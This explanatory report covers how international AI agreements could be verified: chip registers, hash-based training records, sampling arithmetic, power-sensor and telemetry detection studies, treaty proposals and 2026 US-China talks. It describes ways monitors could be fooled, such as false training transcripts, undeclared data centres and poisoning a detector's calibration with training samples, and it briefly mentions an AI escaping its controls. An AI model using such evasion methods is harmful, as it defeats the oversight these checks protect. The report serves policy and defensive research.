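A company can erase or shred a drive in front of an inspector. If the drive will be reused, the inspector can fill it completely with random data and read it all back. If the data comes back unchanged, and the drive could not have fetched it from elsewhere, the drive has no room left for the old weights. These methods prove that one device no longer holds the model, but they cannot rule out other copies.

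Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty when a state claims to have given up its whole stock, since it might have hidden some. But they can compare the amount it gave up with the amount its plants could have produced, and a large gap gives them a reason to search. Nothing comparable limits how many copies of a file a company could have made.

A promise to delete a model's weights is therefore believable only if someone has watched them continuously since training. That might be possible for a model trained under an agreement, on machines whose connections both sides monitor. For models that already exist, inspectors would have to trust the company's account of every backup, every employee's access and every past intrusion. If the weights have been published, the company cannot give a full account, because strangers hold copies.

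A hidden copy of a model loses some of its commercial value as better models appear, which weakens one motive for keeping it. But it keeps all its abilities, so if a model can help someone make a biological weapon today, a forgotten backup will still be able to do so in ten years unless defences have improved.

### What secrecy achieved for nuclear designs

People can copy bomb designs as easily as weights, so nuclear history also includes attempts to control information. Before the first atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their nuclear fission research secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a study by Grace that found Szilard's success limited or ambiguous at best, although his efforts probably contributed to later censorship.

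The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, had much stricter secrecy, but Soviet spies still obtained its secrets. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Ord, another author in Hatz's review, concludes that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

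Controls on publication did little better in their best-known test. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case months later, after other people had worked out the same ideas and a newspaper had published similar information.

Only about ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, much more because fissile material is hard to produce than because designs were kept secret. The Soviet Union had stolen designs but still had to build a reactor and produce plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model and needs only rented computers to run it.

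In one respect, though, weights are easier to protect than bomb designs. A scientist can remember the main idea of a bomb, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Ord's warning therefore applies more directly to training methods than to weights. A company might keep a model's weights secure for years while rivals learned how to train an equally capable model.

Secrecy can also undermine an agreement. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that it can damage decision-making within organisations and the trust that cooperation requires. If two countries promise to guard their weights, each has to show the other enough of its security to be believed, but whatever it shows could help a spy.

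### Baker's case for optimism and the replies

Baker is cautiously optimistic about treaties on large-scale AI training, which uses thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could check these chips without having to count copies of weights. States would first need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited verification system that they could strengthen later, as they did with nuclear safeguards after Iraq. Baker argues that, with these preparations, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control.

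Newer work mostly accepts this distinction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that a finished model is intangible but argues that its development is not, because it takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds parallels between nuclear material and advanced chips, since inspectors can count both and only a few suppliers make either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* is more sceptical, warning that an "IAEA for AI" without a substitute for physical evidence would copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation".

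Hatz defends the comparison even where it fails, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear method would not work for AI. That is a fair reason to study the IAEA's system, but not to copy it. The parts that depend on scarce, measurable material could apply to chips, but they would reveal little about an already trained model running on a few ordinary machines.

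## What an international agreement on AI could check

Inspectors can count advanced chips, visit the data centres that hold them and measure the electricity they use, but they cannot count copies of a model's weights. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore build most of their schemes around chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms. An agreement based on chips can check new training fairly well but can do much less about models that already exist.

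### Registers, inspections and workload checks

A chip register lists every advanced AI chip with its serial number and owner. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes starting the register at the factory, because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could then make suitable chips. Monitors would count the silicon wafers leaving each plant, and whoever last held a missing batch would be held responsible for it. The register would record each chip's final buyer, and owners would report later sales and losses.

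Inspectors visiting a site pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. An owner who has secretly resold some chips will eventually be unable to produce one. Unregistered chips are harder to find, because inspectors don't know where to look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests looking from above for heat from hidden data centres, watching for unusual electricity use and rewarding whistleblowers. These methods work best against large sites. If each chip and its cooling together draw one kilowatt, 10,000 hidden chips need 10 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might also use.

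Workload checks examine what the registered chips are doing. The simplest checks use a sensor on a chip's power cable. Training a model draws current in a different pattern from answering users' requests, so the sensor can raise an alarm when the pattern doesn't fit the work the operator has declared.

Recomputation is more precise. A device on the network cable records a hash of everything that enters and leaves the machines. Later, inspectors choose some records at random, and the operator loads the original data into a sealed computer. That computer checks that the data match the hashes, then repeats the calculation to see whether the declared model produced the original outputs. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya favours this method because totals, such as the number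 of operations used in training, reveal little about which models a company runs or what it uses them for.

### Shavit's method, step by step

Shavit's method is meant to show whether a registered chip took part in a forbidden training run.

1. The chip keeps records. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies that part to the owner's storage and computes its hash. It keeps the hash where the owner cannot change it. In Shavit's worked example, this happens about once every ten days.
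2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the full weights saved along the way. Inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random. They confirm each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must identify the run that produced it. The developer loads the transcript into a cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved weights.
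5. If the transcript is genuine, programs on the same cluster check whether the run broke the rules, for example by using too many operations. Inspectors learn the answer without seeing the data or the weights.

If a developer had carried out a forbidden training run, its chips would hold hashes that no permitted run could have produced. The developer would have to reveal the run, invent a false transcript or refuse to cooperate, and refusing would itself be suspicious.

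The fourth step is the weakest. Repeating the same training never gives exactly the same weights, because of small variations in the hardware, so the cluster has to accept near matches, which leaves some room for cheating. Researchers have already fooled earlier tests of this kind, and Shavit left a secure version as an open problem. But even an imperfect set of tests could deter cheating, because the developer has to submit its transcript before it knows which tests inspectors will use.

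Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this work from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from keeping records. A power sensor could show whether an exempt chip was training a model.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

Suppose 1% of registered chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors check 300 chips at random. Each check has a 99% chance of missing the run. The chance that all 300 miss it is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips. This holds whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million.

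But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 chips, and a cheat can use far fewer. Shavit's calculations use Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At full speed, about 3,200 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. That is 0.03% of 10 million, so inspectors would need about 9,400 random checks over the year to have the same 95% chance.

The calculation also assumes that every relevant chip carries evidence and that inspectors recognise it. With one record per chip every ten days on average, about 5% of chips would have no record after a month, which lowers the chance of detection with 300 checks from 95% to 94%. The second assumption matters more, because the chance would fall from 95% to 78% if false transcripts fooled inspectors half the time, independently for each chip.

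Above all, the calculation assumes that every chip is on the register. With 10,000 unregistered H100s running at full speed, a country could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months. Inspectors could not catch it by sampling registered chips, however many they checked. In an online discussion of Cankaya's design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the system fails if a government can build data centres the other side doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, calling this a very important problem with a mostly political solution. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a similar recording device, also leaves undeclared chips out of scope.

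A new register of AI chips would be incomplete from the start. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of these chips, and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. Inspectors could hope to catch only training runs that need more computing power than the unregistered chips could provide together.

The number of inspectors looks manageable. Shavit estimated that catching a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a month, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 checks a year in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The number grows in proportion to the number of chips, so 100 million chips would require about 2,300 inspectors.

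### Which promises inspectors could verify

An agreement could contain at least four different promises about models, and these methods suit some much better than others.

| Promise | What inspectors could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No new training above a limit | The chip register, records on chips and the type of work they do | Unregistered chips, and training that needs fewer operations each year |
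| Secure storage of weights | Guards, locks, network connections and the results of attempted break-ins | Copies made before inspections began |
| No open release above a capability threshold | Tests before release, and public download sites | Discovery after publication comes too late |
| No use of existing weights | Which models run in registered data centres | A few chips elsewhere are enough |

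Violations of a ban on open release are easy to detect because a published model is public. Inspectors could also trace a model to its developer if the developer had to submit hashes of its weights during training. Changing one weight changes the hash, so inspectors might have to compare the weights themselves on the trusted cluster. But a government could claim that thieves had released the model. The ban therefore depends on the security of the stored weights, as well as on the tests that decide which models are above the threshold.

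A promise not to use existing weights is the hardest to verify because running a model takes little equipment. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those eight among 10 million registered chips, inspectors would have to check about 3.1 million. They would also have to recognise the banned model, which is hard to distinguish from a permitted one by measuring power use.

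A model's user may not need registered chips. Shavit points out that people can run models on consumer hardware, and that policing this would mean surveillance of personal computers, which Shavit considers ethically unacceptable. A promise to delete the weights would not help much, because inspectors cannot prove that no copy remains. Inspectors could still stop a company from serving a banned model to millions of customers, since that takes large data centres, but a small group that wanted the model for one attack would probably escape notice.

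### How better training methods weaken a compute limit

A limit on new training also weakens over time. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in the 2025 US export rule, and better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. After one year, a developer could stay within the limit and train a model with abilities that previously required up to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

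| Years after signing | Operations needed to match the original 10<sup>26</sup> run | H100 chips needed to do it in a year, at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 350 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 120 |

After three years, a developer could build the model that the agreement was meant to prevent with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far below the limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer that used all the operations allowed could build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations when the countries signed.

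The countries could lower the limit each year, but inspections would then cost more. With 10 million chips, the 9,400 checks a year would grow to about 255,000 by the third year, and the limit would cover many more ordinary research projects. Faster chips would add to the problem because a cheater would need fewer of them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats a compute limit as a substitute for international approval of each developer's evidence that its model is safe. Approval would be better, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define what that evidence should be. A compute limit would be a poor permanent rule, though it could give countries a few years to agree on better tests.

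### Three proposals

The most familiar proposal is an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the nuclear agency's methods as a guide to what an AI agency could do. Such an agency could keep the chip register and send inspectors on behalf of all its members. But *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, leaves open which decisions the agency should make, how to balance global representation against the interests of the leading AI countries, and what should happen to a country that breaks the rules. Until governments settle these questions, the proposal does not specify what the agency would inspect.

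*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, relies more on national governments for non-proliferation. Governments would track advanced chips, protect weights from theft and require safeguards, mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other hostile groups. This needs less trust between rivals, since each government has its own reasons to do it, but it doesn't limit what the leading countries train. The strategy relies on each country's fear that a rival would sabotage its AI projects to keep those countries in check.

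MIRI's 2025 draft treaty proposes the strictest limits on training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the treaty would monitor training above certain compute thresholds and restrict or prohibit it, while still allowing people to run models. Inspectors would not have to find every copy of existing weights, which is nearly impossible, but they would have to distinguish training from running a model on every monitored chip. Any model that was already dangerous when the treaty was signed would remain in use.

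| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-like agency | Whatever its members agree | International inspectors | Its rules and powers |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, non-proliferation part | Access to chips, weights and dangerous abilities | National governments | Training by the leading countries |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above set thresholds | Monitors of registered hardware | Use of existing models |

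The three could be combined. National chip tracking is useful even without a treaty, and an agency could later take over the records. But a training limit signed before the register was reasonably complete would mainly constrain countries that complied voluntarily.

### Secrecy, sovereignty and concentrated power

Inspections could expose military plans, customers' data and training methods. The main safeguard is the trusted cluster, where inspectors would see only whether a run passed. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together, where neither can read the other's data. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings could remove a server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral site.

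This moves the risk to the neutral data centre, which would hold both sides' most valuable secrets during each check and be an obvious target for spies. Neither side can fully inspect an advanced chip that the other might have altered, so Cankaya proposes repeating each calculation on computers from different suppliers and comparing the results. A power sensor reveals much less than recomputation but can verify fewer rules. Two rivals might reasonably begin with sensors and add recomputation once both had tested the neutral site.

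Some object that an agreement would infringe on a country's sovereignty by letting a rival decide what it may do with its own computers. Shavit replies that the system depends on each country's continuing consent, as nuclear inspections do. That answers the objection about coercion but makes the agreement harder to enforce, because a country that can refuse inspections can also leave, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would keep its chips and could start a large training run the next day. A required notice period would help only if the other countries could respond before it ended.

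An agreement could also concentrate power. Whoever approves large training runs decides who may build the most capable models, and the countries that already have such models would gain most from a freeze. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls for guardrails against abuse of this power. Shavit's method includes one, since it exempts personal computers and small training runs. Shavit also argues that a few companies already control huge numbers of chips with little public oversight, so doing nothing concentrates power too. This is a good argument for oversight, but not for letting the strongest countries run it. An agency would be easier to defend if those countries had to accept the same inspections as everyone else, which the five recognised nuclear powers never did.

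### How ready the tools are

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 what countries could verify at once and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
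| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One forecast assumed difficult conditions, including training spread over many small sites, rapid improvement in methods and secret military uses of AI. New security features inside chips would take years to design and spread. Equipment outside the chips, such as network recorders, might be ready after several months of focused work. The forecast depends on governments making that effort. In July 2026, researchers at leading AI developers wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026).

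Some tools have since improved. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested whether programs could recognise training that an operator was trying to disguise. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published such a test. They used readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, and tried 20 families of disguise on nine chip models. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguises it had not seen before. The method would also work only if operators could not falsify the readings.

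An outside sensor avoids that last problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson then trained a program on permitted work, without examples of cheating, to flag anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

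These results are impressive, but the test was limited. The model had 168 million weights, about a ninth as many as the full GPT-2, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 produced false alarms at the same rate, there would be about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would need a second, automatic check, perhaps recomputation, to decide which alarms mattered.

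Kimpson also found a way to defeat the method without alerting inspectors. The program sets its alarm level from recordings of permitted work on the operator's own chip. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work, the program stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether and raised no extra alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip did while they made the recordings.

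Recomputation is at an earlier stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 specialists, describes a prototype that tolerates the small variations between repeated calculations. It also describes two alternatives. Confidential computing, in which a chip certifies what it is running, is not yet practical for the largest models and offers limited protection against physical attack. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its data, have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the calculation itself, though the gap is closing.

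The engineering firm Amodo is building a recomputation system on a rack of H200 chips. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo asks governments and companies which promises they most want to verify, because some tools can verify only one. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing a wider set of tools on 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the institute will plan attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan, and both will publish the failures.

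Lucid plans to finish within 18 months but says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to extend such a system from two servers to 100,000 chips. Lucid also cites a review by Amodo that rates the security of recomputation servers and the physical inspection of sites as behind schedule. Both are needed to turn a laboratory method into an inspection, so the five-year estimate by Harack and colleagues still looks more realistic than a treaty with full verification in 2027.

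### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*, 2026).

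Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

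Even with detailed terms, this promise would be among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues expected that five years of work would allow only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, because the devices move around and governments keep them secret. An inspector could confirm that a control panel has a button for a human to press, but not that the human has time to think before pressing it.

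None of the reported commitments limits training, registers chips, protects weights or restricts open releases. The leaders did not agree on the general approach either. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

One government could still use the incident channel to ask the other about a suspected theft of weights or an AI system that had escaped its controls before assuming an attack, though it would learn only what the other side chose to say. The dialogue could go further without a treaty if specialists from both countries tried to fool a power sensor on a few ordinary chips. Both sides would learn how much they could trust such a sensor without having to reveal a model.
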